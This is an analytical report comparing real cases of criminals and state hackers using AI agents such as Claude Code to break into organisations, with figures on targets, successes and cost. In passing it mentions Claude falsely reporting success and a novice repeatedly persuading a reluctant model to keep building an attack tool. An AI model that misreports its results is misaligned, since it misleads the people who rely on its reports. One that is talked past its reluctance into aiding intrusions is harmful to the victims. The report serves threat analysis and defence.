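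Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found more than 20 apparently malicious control panels for Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents. Their operators had left them open to anyone on the internet. In *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), Fagerland writes that most control panels of this general type require a login. None of the open ones showed obvious signs of state-sponsored hacking, but Fagerland assumes state hackers know how to secure theirs.

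Careful attackers are therefore mostly missing from these studies. Many of them are probably more skilled, so the known cases may make the typical attacker with an AI agent look less competent than they are.

Beginners who fail are also missing from the evidence. The OALABS attacker's logs were found on the friend's server only because the attacker had taken it over. Someone who installed Claude Code at home, attacked a few companies for a weekend and gave up would have left the logs on their own computer, where no victim would find them. Logs found this way can't show whether most beginners succeed or almost none do.

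Despite this bias, one real case is enough to show that such an attack is possible. But the bias weakens any claim about how common or successful these attackers are. AI companies can judge that better because they can also see failed attempts, although Anthropic publishes only its most notable cases. A count of the accounts that tried to break into something, with the share that succeeded, would be more useful here than another dramatic example.

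### Other intrusions with AI agents

The earliest case in the comparison is the data-extortion campaign described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The operator gave Claude Code a written guide that included techniques for stealing credentials and a seven-step checklist for new networks. The guide suggests that the operator already knew something about hacking, although an AI could have helped write it.

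The largest recent case is one of the operations that Fagerland watched through open Cairn panels. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents had been attacking online shops since 25 September 2026. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and the agents appeared to use both DeepSeek and Claude Code.

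The table compares these cases with others that have usable figures. The skill column combines the sources' ratings with what they report about the operators' backgrounds and methods.

| Operation | Operator's apparent skill | Targets | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The OALABS case, from February 2026 | Low | Not in the press accounts | At least 14 companies | OALABS |
| Data extortion, reported August 2025 | Some, judging by the written guide | Not given as a total | Potentially at least 17 organisations | Anthropic |
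| State espionage, September 2025 | High | Roughly 30 organisations | A handful | Anthropic |
| FortiGate campaign, early 2026 | Low to medium | Not given | More than 600 devices | AWS |
| Theft of credentials from web servers, reported August 2026 | Intermediate operator, novice-to-intermediate developer | 9,180 machines on a list | Data from 54 targets | Cisco Talos |
| Political hacktivist, spring 2026 | Not rated, but used a previously undocumented flaw | 42 organisations or other entities | At least 14 | Anthropic |
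| Chinese-speaking espionage group, reported September 2026 | Included computing students, one with a security internship | Roughly 50 organisations | Three described | Anthropic |
| Russian espionage, reported September 2026 | High | More than 20 organisations | At least eight, counting only stolen mail | Anthropic |
| Attacks on online shops, autumn 2026 | Unknown | More than 1,200 sites | More than 100 companies | Claims Journal |

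Success rates calculated from these figures are a poor measure of skill, because the attackers chose their targets differently. The hacktivist got into about one target in three, the hacker of online shops about one in 12, and the thief of web-server credentials about one in 170. But a list of 9,180 machines is a rough first selection, while the state group had picked major technology companies and government agencies, which are usually much harder to enter.

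*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a commentary on the state group's case, suggests that Claude's false claims of success may also explain the group's low success rate. Hard targets seem at least as likely a reason. In either case, the expert group had fewer reported break-ins with a 2025 model than the OALABS attacker had with Opus 4.5, which doesn't show that the experts were less skilled.

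"Success" also covers different outcomes. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the hacker took from most of the online shops. One victim said the affected site was standalone and held only product support information. The OALABS attacker, by contrast, copied a whole production database at some companies.

Reuters writes about a single hacker, but Fagerland's article treats the Chinese-language activity as a cluster and sometimes calls it a group, so there may have been more than one attacker. Fagerland counts more than 1,100 attack projects on 14 panels and describes extensive automation for feeding in new tasks. Someone had to set up that automation, so the short instructions don't show that the operator was a beginner. Fagerland was impressed by the agents' methods and said, "It's not script kiddie stuff," but that comment is about the agents' abilities and doesn't establish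 how much the operator knew.

Two further cases have too little detail to add to the table. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code while breaking into six organisations in late June 2026. Claims Journal mentions a spree in which agents helped to breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records. As with The DFIR Report's case, neither account includes a good measure of the operator's skill.

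Anthropic nevertheless concludes, in a heading of its September 2026 report, that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Several of the operators in its own cases were fairly sophisticated, though, including suspected state hackers and affiliates of an established extortion group. The hacktivist is a better example, because one person built a custom scanner and a large search engine for stolen personal data with Claude's help. But Anthropic doesn't say how well that person could already program.

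### The evidence that skill still matters

The main evidence against AI replacing hacking skill comes from Cisco Talos, which compared operators across a wide range of ability. It concluded that a person's existing skill largely determines how effectively they can use AI and how much they achieve. Novices created malicious tools that technically worked, but the tools had limited functions and the novices could do little to update or improve them.

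One of these novices wanted to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic from nearly 2,000 Android TVs that the novice seemed to control. The AI wrote the basic tool, but when the devices failed to connect properly, the operator couldn't fix the problem and had to keep persuading an increasingly reluctant model to help. Another novice was hoping to collect rewards for finding flaws, and told the model to be creative when the results were disappointing. The Portuguese-speaking tester who asked about cookies had the AI try around 1.9 million passwords, none of which worked.

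Skilled operators achieved much more with similar models. The people behind Hephaestus, an automated attack framework, divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents with 15 written playbooks. The framework could run unattended from the first survey of a target to lasting access. Its operators broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia.

The Talos finding deserves a lot of weight because the study covers many operators, while the OALABS report covers only one. If novices usually have limited success, the OALABS attacker may have been unusually lucky or persistent. The competition studies support the same conclusion.

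The Talos findings are weaker because its analysts had to judge skill from the files they found, which were sometimes mostly the AI's output. For the person who stole credentials from web servers, they had no conversations, only instructions, tools, logs and results. If they treated clumsy tools as a sign of low skill, they would find that unskilled people make clumsy tools whether or not that is true. Talos also doesn't report how many novices there were or what share of them succeeded at anything.

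The two accounts may be compatible. A traffic-flooding tool or a mail system has to keep working, so its owner needs someone who can maintain it. A break-in through a known vulnerability has to work only once, and the attacker can try another company if it fails. Claude could have failed against hundreds of companies and still left the attacker with 14 victims. Novices may therefore do relatively well at simple intrusions but badly at building anything that lasts. Testing this would require the number of failed attempts, which is missing.

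Skill may also matter more after the theft. The extortionist in Anthropic's 2025 case demanded between $75,000 and about $500,000 from victims. The OALABS attacker had a similar agent and a ranked list of companies, but doesn't seem to have known how to make money from them.

### Scale and cost

The cases are more consistent on whether AI increases the scale of attacks than on whether it replaces skill. AWS writes that the number and variety of the FortiGate actor's tools would normally indicate a well-resourced development team, but one person or a very small group had produced them with AI. It attributes the actor's advantage to efficiency and scale rather than deeper technical ability. Anthropic also found individual operators handling dozens of victims at once.

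The best cost estimate comes from the attacks on online shops. Fagerland put the price of the AI use at roughly $5,000, or about $50 for each successful break-in. Spread over all 1,200 sites, that is about $4 a site. A successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours, during which the agents did the work. At $4 a try, someone who succeeded only once in 170 attempts would pay about $700 per victim. The estimate leaves out servers and the hacker's own time, and the OALABS attacker may have paid less by using stolen accounts.

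Anthropic argues that AI reduces the skill and labour each campaign needs while leaving the possible profits largely unchanged, so targets that used to be too small become worth attacking. A small firm with an unpatched server might once have escaped because no competent hacker would spend a day on it, but an AI agent can do that work instead.

Experienced hackers also benefit from AI agents. Eyal Sela of Gambit Security estimated that an agent probably made one group of extortionists "30, 40, 50 percent faster", according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. Many of their commands failed at first, and they refined their instructions until some worked. A rise in break-ins therefore wouldn't by itself show that beginners are responsible, because the same tools let existing criminals attack more companies.
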